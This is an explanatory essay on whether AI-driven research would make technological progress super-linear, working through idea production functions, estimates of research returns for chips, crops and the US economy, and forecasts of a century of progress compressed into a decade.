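# Would AI-driven research make technological progress super-linear? The argument and the record of electricity and other general-purpose technologies

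## What super-linear progress would mean

Technological progress is super-linear if doubling the amount of research more than doubles the progress. This matters to the debate about artificial intelligence because AI systems already do some research, and some forecasters expect them to do most of it before long. The amount of research could then grow much faster than the number of human scientists ever has. Long before AI, economists were already asking how much progress additional research brings in crops, computer chips and whole national economies.

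The forecasters argue, roughly, that once AI can do research, it multiplies research effort because adding computers adds researchers, and that technology responds more than proportionally to that effort. They also argue that the gains build on one another, with each new use of the technology opening the way to others, as is usually said of electricity. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* frames the disagreement as whether AI is "just another general-purpose technology", with effects that arrive over decades, or differs in kind because it automates invention itself.

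A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. An invention in the method of invention makes research more productive, as the microscope did. The light bulb was neither, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use it as their example of an invention that raises productivity growth only temporarily. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting the bulb. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed at its new level, but its growth rate fell back.

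### Effort, technology and the equation between them

Research effort here means effective researcher hours, which are hours of research adjusted for quality so that human and AI work can be added together. The technology level, A, measures how good a technology is, such as the density of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of an algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose from 1 to 700.

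For a whole economy, A is usually total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the output that labour and capital leave unexplained, and their estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of China after 1978, where one set of estimates shows total factor productivity growing by 3.6 per cent a year up to 2004 and another shows almost no growth. Any estimate of how an economy's technology responds to research is subject to the same uncertainty.

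The standard equation linking effort to technology comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Economists call it an idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is research effort at a given moment, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures parallel returns, the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when effort at that moment rises by 1 per cent. It falls below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures idea difficulty, the percentage by which research productivity (the growth that a given amount of effort yields) falls when the technology level rises by 1 per cent. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

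This gives the pace of progress at one instant. To get the level of technology that a whole history of research produces, one has to add up the instants, and Erdil and colleagues write out the solution:

A(now)^β − A(start)^β = β × θ × (the sum of E^λ over the period)

So A^β increases linearly with accumulated effort, while A may grow much faster or slower. Once A has risen so far that its starting value no longer matters, A^β is proportional to accumulated effort. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research and write as r, is then roughly the number of times technology doubles when accumulated effort doubles.

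We count accumulated effort because today's technology rests on all the work that people have done on it so far. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) points out that doubling the workforce does not immediately double the level of technology. It counts 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100 people working for a year. The definition of r includes "roughly" because the same number of hours can produce different amounts of progress, depending on how many people work at once. If λ is 0.75, 200 people working for one year achieve only about 1.7 times what 100 people achieve in a year, whereas 100 people working for two years add twice as much to A^β as they would in one year.

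### Three claims that share a word

Someone who calls progress super-linear may mean any of these:

- The pace of progress rises more than in proportion to the number of researchers at work at one moment (λ above 1).
- The level of technology rises more than in proportion to accumulated research effort (r above 1).
- Growth over time is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

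A λ above 1 would mean that each researcher gets more done as the number of researchers grows. Few economists defend this, and Jones's model rules it out by assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets λ at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold. Whether r exceeds 1 also depends on β. If λ were 2 and β were 4, doubling the number of researchers would quadruple today's pace, but r would be only 0.5. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.25, r would be 2, even though researchers would get badly in each other's way.

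How far accumulated effort raises technology, A, depends heavily on β. Suppose accumulated effort doubles and λ is 1, so that crowding has no effect. If β is 3.1, an estimate for the aggregate economy that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, A rises by a factor of about 1.25. If β is 1, A doubles, and if β is 0.2, A rises by a factor of 32.

That last figure assumes we count effort from the beginning of the field. With β at 0.2, A has to grow 100,000-fold for A^β to grow tenfold. An analyst who starts counting halfway through a field's history would therefore see a much smaller jump when measured effort doubles, even though the field itself is the same.

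In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts growth over time as super-exponential only if it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. This test is stricter than requiring the growth rate to rise. A rate that rose every year from 2 per cent towards a ceiling of 3 per cent would fail it.

### Why high returns need not mean accelerating growth

The last two claims on the list are separate. Even if each doubling of effort multiplies technology by 32, growth does not necessarily take off.

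Even a high r need not make the growth rate rise. Take a field with an r of 5 (λ of 1, β of 0.2), which is a very generous figure. Suppose it has absorbed 50,000 researcher-years so far and 1,000 researchers keep working on it every year. Accumulated effort takes 50 years to double, and in that time A rises 32-fold, or about 7 per cent a year. The next doubling takes 100,000 researcher-years, or 100 years, so the same 32-fold rise is only about 3.5 per cent a year. With constant yearly effort, accumulated effort grows in proportion to time t, so A grows as t^5 and its growth rate is 5/t. That rate falls every year, from 10 per cent at year 50 to 5 per cent at year 100 and 2.5 per cent at year 200.

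The same example shows that the phrase "gains build on one another" is ambiguous, because absolute gains can increase while the growth rate falls. In this field, with effort held fixed, a doubling of A makes each year's improvement about 74 per cent larger in absolute terms, so past advances do help to produce bigger ones. But the improvement is smaller as a share of the doubled A, and the growth rate drops by about 13 per cent.

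Constant effort would produce a rising growth rate only if β were negative, so that each advance made the next percentage point of growth easier to get. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration", in which growth speeds up as technology advances while outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed. They report strong evidence of the opposite in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If β were exactly zero, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth for ever.

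If research effort rises by a constant percentage every year, technology eventually does too, at r times that rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4 per cent growth in researchers, λ of 0.75 and β of 2.4, which gives total factor productivity growth of 1.25 per cent a year. A larger r would make this growth faster, but it would still be exponential. A one-off jump in effort would raise the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate, much as the light bulb did for output per hour. Suppose AI made research effort ten times larger and effort then went back to growing as before. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, technology would grow faster for a while, then return to its old growth rate and end up about 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

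What does connect r to acceleration is research effort that grows with technology. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be the amount of research labour that a unit of computing delivers. With a fixed stock of computing, c, research effort is c × A. Putting that into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

and the growth rate now rises with A whenever λ exceeds β, which is to say whenever r exceeds 1. The table compares the two situations for the three values of β, with λ at 1 throughout.

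| β | r | Growth rate after A doubles, effort constant | Growth rate after A doubles, effort proportional to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.32 | 12% of its former value | 23% of its former value |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% (unchanged) |
| 0.2 | 5 | 87% | 174% |

Progress accelerates only in the bottom right-hand cell, which requires both a high return to research and a feedback loop in which better technology increases research effort. The most disputed example of such a loop is AI that improves AI.

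Human history may contain a slower loop of the same kind. More people meant more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. Davidson and colleagues note that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. They interpret this as a long-run r above 1, where people are both what the process produces and the researchers who improve it.

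Cunningham and colleagues observe, however, that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement in some way, and they say that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration. They also distinguish acceleration from an "intelligence explosion", which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. In the simple equation above, both occur once r exceeds 1, but Ord shows that this is a quirk of the equation's form. If a quantity grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, its growth would be super-exponential, but it would still be finite on every date.

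Very fast progress does not require super-linearity. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade, and their values of λ and β imply an r of about 0.31. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years, a rise of about ten million times, and total factor productivity ends up around 50 times higher. That is a poor return on the effort, but it amounts to more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. The calculation assumes that AI thinking can fully substitute for every other research input, including laboratories and slow experiments, which MacAskill and Moorhouse account for separately. Still, it shows that their case depends on how fast effort grows, with technology responding far less than proportionally.

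### The units of A

The returns to research, r, depend on how one measures the technology. Suppose an engineer records a machine's speed and a colleague records the square of that speed. Whenever speed grows by 1 per cent, its square grows by about 2 per cent. The research effort is the same, so the colleague's β is half as large and r is twice as large.

This is not a contrived worry. One can count the transistors along a millimetre of a chip or the transistors on a square millimetre, and if they sit in a regular grid the second number is the square of the first. An r of 0.7 for the line is an r of 1.4 for the area. The same research on the same chips would count as sub-linear on one measure and super-linear on the other. (λ does not change, because doubling the workforce speeds up both measures by the same proportion.)

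Logarithmic scales distort the shape of progress more. Ord's example is computer chess, where progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the usual rating. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which is based on the odds of winning. By that measure, progress has been exponential. Similarly, a score that rises as t^10 rises only as 10 × log(t) on a logarithmic scale.

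Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing among a measure, its logarithm and its exponential by picking the version for which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. The rule is sensible and solves the chess problem, but it can't determine r, because if A passes the test, so do its square and its cube.

The ambiguity goes away when A measures the supply of AI research labour. The research group Epoch AI uses such a measure in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, where A is the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computing yields. Doubling A then doubles the research workforce, and r above 1 means that the larger workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Squaring the measure would no longer affect the conclusion, because r would double but research effort would rise only with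 the square root of the new A, and the two changes would cancel. For the general case, Cunningham and colleagues multiply together the return to research, the responsiveness of research effort to AI capabilities, and the responsiveness of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. Progress accelerates only if the product exceeds 1.

Real data seldom come in such convenient units. Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 means less for some of its own estimates of r, which concern the computing needed to train a system or the number of examples it needs to learn from. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any software improvement as a "doubling" if it helps AI research as much as doubling the efficiency of running the AI would. Crop yields and chip density have no natural conversion of that sort. We can't tell from an r of 1.4 for chip density whether progress would accelerate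 unless we also know how much extra research effort a doubling of density brings.

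## How far accumulated research effort raises technology

Economists estimate the returns to research, r, by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The estimate is about 0.3 for the United States economy as a whole but about 5 for computer chips, which have improved much faster than accumulated research effort has grown.

### The case for super-linear returns

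Most improvements change a machine or a program by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. A better way of sorting data might make a program 10 per cent faster whether it was slow or fast before. Ten such improvements multiply speed by 2.6 and twenty multiply it by 6.7, so doubling the number of improvements more than doubles the speed.

In the idea production function with λ at 1, returns to accumulated research effort are linear only if β is 1. A machine ten times better than its ancestor then needs ten times as much research for its next 10 per cent improvement. That is already a steep rise in difficulty, and any smaller β gives more than proportional returns. People often treat linear returns as the normal case and anything better as an extreme assumption, but that looks arbitrary, because logic alone doesn't favour one value of β over another. The choice has to rest on what past research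 has delivered.

In semiconductors, the standard example, the number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially since the early 1970s. Research spending has also grown exponentially, but much more slowly, so technology has risen as a power of effort greater than 1. The same may be true elsewhere, since performance curves, which chart a technology's cost or performance over time, show exponential improvement in many fields, and some algorithms have improved roughly as fast as hardware. Research spending in general has grown by only a few per cent a year, so any technology that improved faster than that looks like a case of super-linear returns.

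That last step is weak because performance curves seldom record the research behind the improvement. Total research spending is a poor substitute, since a young field can grow from almost nothing while the total grows slowly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tried to measure both research and improvement for the same technologies, but found few for which they could. The price of light has a good historical record, but Erdil and colleagues report that Bloom's team left it out because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and nobody could say how much research had gone into all of them together.

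### Counting researchers and their results

Bloom and colleagues count "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those earnings average $100,000, a firm that spends $100 million on research has 1,000 effective researchers, even if part of the money went on equipment. The method also partly adjusts for quality, because a firm that runs out of first-rate scientists will pay weaker ones less, so they add less to the count. Research productivity is the technology's yearly growth rate divided by this count.

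The estimate for chips adds up the relevant research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. This effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing by 35 per cent a year, doubling about every two years. Research productivity, the percentage growth produced per researcher, therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year.

Research productivity has fallen similarly across the whole economy. Here technology is total factor productivity, and effort is American investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but includes software, books and films. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for less than a factor of 2 of that fall, and the growth in effort accounts for the rest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the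 United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate steady.

Research productivity fell for the economy as a whole, as measured by total factor productivity, which includes the gains from inventors moving to new technologies, such as from steam to electricity to semiconductors. Studying one technology at a time would miss those gains. Each technology could run into diminishing returns while overall progress continued at the old rate with the same number of researchers.

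American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans between 1969 and 2009, but their yields showed no lasting acceleration. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is also counted, the increase was about fivefold for corn and sevenfold for soybeans. Research productivity still fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, but it rose slightly for cotton, where research effort grew 1.7-fold.

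In medicine the researchers had to use cruder measures. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. New drug approvals per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of their 1970 level. For cancer, the team divided the years of life saved by the number of published clinical trials. That ratio fell from more than 8 years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over 1 year in 2006. It had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, though, so research in a field may get easier for a while before it gets harder.

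The final results cover publicly listed companies and use growth in sales, employment or market value as a proxy for new ideas. Research productivity fell by around 10 per cent a year on average, but companies differed widely. It rose in about 12 per cent of the 469 firms that the team could follow for three decades. These are the weakest data in the study, because a firm's sales can grow for many reasons unrelated to invention.

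### How chips support both sides

β follows from two growth rates. In the idea production function with λ at 1, the growth rate of A is proportional to E divided by A^β. If technology grows at a steady percentage, that ratio must stay constant, so E has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. And A^β grows at β times the rate of A. Therefore

β = growth rate of research effort ÷ growth rate of technology

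For chips this is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2, and r is 1 ÷ 0.2, or about 5. Counting doublings gives the same answer. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort doubled just over 4 times. (If effort had been growing at the same rate before 1971, accumulated effort doubled just over 4 times as well.)

When growth is not quite steady, Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of technology. This gives 3.4 for the economy, close to the 3.1 that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from the later, published version of the study. The table lists the results, counting crop protection as part of crop research.

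| Technology | Rise in yearly research effort | Change in research productivity per year | β | r, if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
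| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 | not defined |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have by far the smallest positive β, because chips improved so much. Each 1 per cent rise in chip density made research only about 0.2 per cent less productive, but density rose about three-million-fold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept spending heavily on chip research despite its falling productivity because so many industries wanted better chips.

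This is why people on both sides of the argument can cite the same study. Ideas are getting harder to find if β is above 0, and returns to accumulated effort are super-linear if β is below λ. Both claims are true for chips, but only the first is true for the economy as a whole.

The result for chips holds across a wide range of estimates of how much research went into them. Under the study's other ways of adding up the industry's spending, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, which puts r between about 7 and 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an r of about 2.6, but this greatly exaggerates the growth in effort because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. For r to fall to 1, research effort would have had to grow as much as the chips improved, by a factor of about three million.

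The choice of output matters more. If a chip's benefit to people rises only with the fifth root of its transistor count, then r is about 1 when output is measured by benefit. A past r of 5 also doesn't guarantee the same in future. If r stayed at 5, ten times as much accumulated research would make chips 100,000 times denser, but engineers can't keep shrinking components that are already approaching the size of atoms.

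### New ideas from old ones

Another argument for super-linear returns is that many inventions combine two existing ones. Thomas Edison described arriving at domestic electric lighting by combining his lamp with the idea of a gas distribution network. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) takes this example from the economist Martin Weitzman, who built a theory of growth on such combinations in 1998. He compared ideas to plants that a breeder crosses to get new varieties, which the breeder can then cross again.

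A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. If a fixed share of all pairs turned into useful new ideas every year, doubling the stock would also double its percentage growth rate. This corresponds to β = −1 in the idea production function, and growth would accelerate without limit even if the number of researchers stayed constant.

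Measured values of β for the economy are above 3, so some other effect outweighs the growth in pairs. Weitzman's explanation was that somebody has to develop each combination to see whether it works. Once there are more untried pairs than researchers can test, extra pairs make no difference, and progress depends on how many they can test. A laboratory that tests 1,000 pairs a year would need about 500 years to test every pair from its first 1,000 ideas.

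The quality of the combinations matters as well. Charles Jones later modelled research as drawing combinations from a distribution with a thin tail, in which very good ones are extremely rare. Suppose the chance that a combination's quality exceeds x is e^(−x). The quality of the best of N combinations is then about ln(N), the natural logarithm of N. This is about 14 for a million combinations and 16 for ten million, so testing ten times as many combinations improves the best result by only about a sixth. Doubling the number of ideas quadruples the number of possible pairs, but adds only about 1.4 to the quality of the best pair.

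But combinations can have more than two ingredients. A set of n ideas has 2^n subsets, and ln(2^n) is about 0.69 × n. If researchers could search all the subsets, the best combination would improve in proportion to the number of ideas. The growth in the number of combinations would offset the scarcity of good ones, so a stock of ideas that grew exponentially would make technology grow exponentially, without acceleration.

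Just 30 ideas form more than a billion subsets, so this requires researchers to dismiss nearly all combinations without testing them. The result also depends on the shape of the tail. If the tail were much fatter, with the chance of exceeding x falling as 1/x, testing ten times as many combinations would typically turn up one ten times as good. So recombination produces super-linear returns only if very good combinations are plentiful or researchers can find them with little effort.

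AI might make it easier to search for ideas to combine, since it can suggest connections between fields that no single researcher knows well. Bazzichi and colleagues model what firms would do with that ability. Each firm tries to combine two ideas and chooses how far apart they are. Distant ideas combine successfully less often, but a success brings a larger advance. AI does some of the research tasks and raises the success rate at every distance, most of all for distant ideas.

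In the model, firms may at first attempt combinations of more distant ideas as the share of automated tasks rises. But a firm profits from an invention only until a rival's invention replaces it, and AI helps the rivals too. Success with a distant combination also opens new lines of research, which attract more competitors. Beyond a certain degree of automation, the threat of replacement can outweigh the firm's gain in ability, and firms then turn to safer combinations of nearby ideas.

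Whether automation slows the growth of knowledge depends on how often advances come and how large they are. Suppose firms make two advances a year and each raises the stock of knowledge by 10 per cent, for total growth of 21 per cent. If automation led them to make three advances of 5 per cent, growth would drop to 16 per cent, but five advances of 5 per cent would raise it to 28 per cent. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, growth can keep rising as automation increases, or rise and then fall.

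Firms in the model turn towards nearby ideas only because it assumes that a distant success creates more opportunities for rivals than a nearby one does. Without that assumption, more automation always leads firms to combine ideas that are further apart. The evidence so far is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Hao and colleagues, who found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study narrowed by nearly 5 per cent. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew scientists towards neglected subjects. After its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had previously been unknown, relative to the others.

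### How much weight the estimates can bear

Two growth rates determine the ratio of λ to β, but not either value separately. If duplication among researchers lowers λ from 1 to 0.75, the β that fits the economy falls from 3.1 to about 2.3, and r stays the same. So disagreements about λ matter less for r than one might expect, provided that growth has been steady. Erdil and colleagues consider the ratio of growth rates good enough for rough estimates but warn that it can mislead when growth is unsteady and λ is small.

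Cotton shows how much the choice of method can affect β. Growth in cotton yields sped up between 1969 and 2009, which is why Bloom and colleagues get a β of −0.9. Taken at face value, that would mean each advance made the next one easier. But cotton research grew by 1.3 per cent a year and yields by about 1.4 per cent, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a β of about +0.9. Erdil and colleagues do not recommend the Bloom team's version of the calculation. Weather and pests also affect yields, so a change in their growth rate is weak evidence for a negative β.

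A more careful method would estimate λ, β and the scale constant θ together, which takes at least four readings of the technology level and usually many more. Erdil and colleagues found that even with extra data, the estimates are often inconclusive. In many fields, no measure of research effort explains the record significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference (a λ of 0). Research may still matter in these fields, but technology and research effort both tend to rise smoothly for decades, and two smooth upward curves contain little information about how one responds to the other. Data from a field where research had stopped and restarted several times would be far more informative.

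Research effort is also hard to measure. Someone explaining progress in chess programs could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure tends to grow faster when a field is new, because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in effort means a lower r. Better instruments and discoveries in neighbouring fields also speed up research without appearing in the count. Bloom and colleagues reply that help from outside the chip industry would have raised its research productivity, so it can't explain why that productivity fell. That is a fair defence of their claim that β is above 0, unless outside help used to be much greater. But it doesn't show how much of the chip industry's r of 5 comes from its own research.

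For the whole economy, the main objection is that total factor productivity is a poor measure of invention. It can fall in a recession, when firms leave machines idle, even though no technology has been lost. Erdil and colleagues note that it also changes with how well an economy directs workers and capital to the firms that use them best. If American firms became better at hiring the right people, total factor productivity would rise without any new inventions.

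These errors would have to be very large to raise r for the economy to 1. Technology would need to have grown as fast as research effort since the 1930s, at 4.3 per cent a year rather than the measured rate of about 1.5 per cent. Alternatively, effort would need to have risen about threefold rather than 23-fold. The statistics probably miss some of the informal inventing of the 1930s, but they would have to miss most of it. So although the exact value of β for the economy is doubtful, an r below 1 looks fairly secure if technology is measured by output per unit of input.

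Estimates based on other measures can be much more favourable. Erdil and colleagues report that a meta-analysis found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, whereas a β above 3 implies strongly diminishing returns. Part of the difference may come from how studies measure output, since many studies of idea production count patents and others use total factor productivity.

### Whether ideas are really getting harder to find

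Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a constant percentage. They acknowledge that this is a convention and that a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

For chips, it matters greatly whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute terms. In percentage terms, each researcher achieved one-eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. But a 35 per cent improvement adds vastly more transistors to a modern chip than to one from 1971. Measured by transistors added, each researcher's yearly achievement rose more than 150,000-fold. In general, absolute gains per researcher rise when β is below 1 and fall when it is above 1. For the economy, absolute gains per researcher also fell,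 by a factor of more than ten since the 1930s, so the pessimistic finding there holds by either measure.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the economy-wide finding. Research might produce fewer ideas than it used to, or ideas might produce less growth, and comparing research spending with productivity can't show which. The paper also objects that economists can make Jones's equation fit any record perfectly by choosing a different β for each industry and period. This is a serious criticism of the estimates in the table, because choosing β to match one ratio of growth rates doesn't test it.

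To study the two steps separately, Fort and colleagues matched American patents to Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm's patenting also became more responsive to its own research spending. A firm that spent 10 per cent more on research obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the mid-2010s. The results were similar for patents that other firms cited often and for "breakthrough" patents, which were unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones.

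They also found a reason to distrust studies of publicly traded companies. These companies' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent over the period. Their patents per dollar also fell, as earlier researchers had reported, but the figure for all firms rose. Much inventive activity had moved out of manufacturing, whose share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 to 12 per cent.

Patent counts, however, measure the number of new ideas, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. In the idea production function with λ at 1, the number of new ideas per unit of effort is proportional to A^(1−β), so it falls as A grows only if β is above 1. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β of 3 but compatible with a β of 0.2 or 0.5, at which percentage growth still gets harder to sustain. If patents were a good measure of technology, the findings would fit super-linear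 returns to accumulated effort better than they fit Romer's assumption that β is exactly 0.

Patents are not a very good measure of invention. Many ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues concede that these could matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. Changes in patent law can also raise the number of patents without any change in invention. But they found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this relationship did not weaken over four decades. It should have weakened if the patent office had simply begun to approve worse ideas.

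The part of firms' growth that their own patents and hiring could not explain did decline, especially after 2007. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals away from their inventions, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, the low r for the economy partly reflects how slowly ideas spread, and this would limit the gains from a large increase in research even if good ideas remained plentiful.

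*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) also finds that research has become more effective for the firms that do it. In census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the extra output that a firm gets from additional research increased sharply. But rivals' research has become more effective too, so each innovation loses its value sooner. A firm's gain can overstate the gain to the economy, because part of the firm's gain comes from customers who switch from a competitor's product.

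The idea production function treats every past hour of research as a permanent contribution to today's technology, but some research may become obsolete. Ando and colleagues find that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of firms' research capital and reduces what it adds to productivity growth. The knowledge behind a displaced product often survives in its successor, so society loses less than the firm does. Still, if some past research stops contributing, technology will rise less than the sum of past effort would suggest, and part of each year's research will replace what earlier research had provided.

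## How many researchers can usefully work at once

A country that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because the new factories can do exactly what the old ones do. Doubling the number of researchers may not double progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, attributes the difference to the nature of ideas. A second identical car is worth about as much as the first, but a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress only if they can find different useful things to do at the same time and then combine the results.

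Parallel returns, λ, measure how far researchers can usefully work at the same time. The value of λ matters much more if AI multiplies the number of researchers within a few years.

Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas to test this month, and each researcher independently picks one at random. Ten researchers will test nine or ten different ideas. A hundred will test only about 63, because many will pick the same idea as someone else, and a thousand will test practically all 100. The first tenfold increase in researchers raises the pace 6.6-fold, and the next raises it only 1.6-fold. With perfect coordination, a hundred researchers could test all 100 ideas, but adding another 900 would not raise the pace any further. So λ in this field falls from close to 1 to close to 0 as the number of researchers grows, whereas the idea production function treats λ as constant.

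### Estimates of λ

Economists have estimated λ many times, with very different results. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only 2.5 times as fast.

That average may be too low. Studies that measured research by labour tended to find higher values, as did those that used instrumental variables, a statistical method for handling measurement error and two-way causation. We would expect both patterns if poor data had hidden part of the effect of research. Spending is an especially awkward measure because, as Erdil and colleagues note, a surge in budgets can raise the price of research, so that twice the money buys less than twice the effort. However, Sequeira and Neves found lower values in studies of rich countries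 alone, where much of the world's research takes place. They also found some evidence of publication bias.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes its much higher λ of 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it rather than measured it. It also cites *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 2000) as some evidence that λ is above 0.5. Jones and Williams fit a model of the economy in which duplicated research is one of four reasons firms might do too much or too little research, and they conclude that firms usually do too little. This evidence is indirect, because they did not count how often researchers repeated one another's work.

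Researchers in a crowded field can overlook new ideas as well as duplicate each other's work. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) reports an analysis of ten broad fields by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that researchers have more trouble recognising innovative work as the number of papers rises. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up judge new papers by how well they fit established ideas. If so, a thousand different discoveries may contribute less than they could, because other researchers overlook most of them. But big fields are often old, and an old field might slow down because its easier discoveries have already been made.

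### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade depends partly on λ. At the ordinary pace of 1.25 per cent a year, technology rises about 3.5-fold in a century, and in their model keeping up that pace takes 4 per cent more researchers every year. Fitting the same 3.5-fold rise into ten years requires technology to advance ten times as fast throughout.

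Because researchers get in one another's way, a tenfold pace requires more than ten times the effort. With λ at 0.75, it takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much. At that pace, ideas also become harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by about 40 per cent a year, instead of 4, to hold the new pace. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by about 29, bringing it to roughly 620 times its original level (21.5 × 29).

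This is why the paper puts the required increase at 600 times or more. That figure is too low, because a century of 4 per cent growth multiplies researchers by about 50, not 29, and the fast decade has to include all of that growth. The corrected figure is nearly 1,100. MacAskill and Moorhouse later use 1,000 as a round figure, then raise it to 10,000 to allow for laboratories and slow experiments.

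Their conservative scenario, in which effort rises ten-million-fold, supplies far more than that. It assumes that developers stop training larger models once AI matches human researchers, but that each year algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing available for running AI doubles. They calculate a 50-fold rise in technology, apparently because they work in one-year steps. Solving the equation exactly gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years of ordinary progress.

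The table repeats the exact calculation for other values of λ. Each row uses the β that would fit the same historical growth, so r stays at about 0.31.

| λ | β | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Years of ordinary progress in the conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 2.5 times | 5 million-fold | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 10 times | 5,000-fold | 220 |
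| 0.75 | 2.4 | 32 times | 1,100-fold | 280 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 times | 500-fold | 310 |

The conclusion changes little for λ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.2, the average in the meta-analysis, the decade brings only about 60 years of progress, even though effort ends up ten million times higher. Most of that increase comes in the last few years, whereas fitting a century of progress into the decade would require effort to jump 100,000-fold at the very start.

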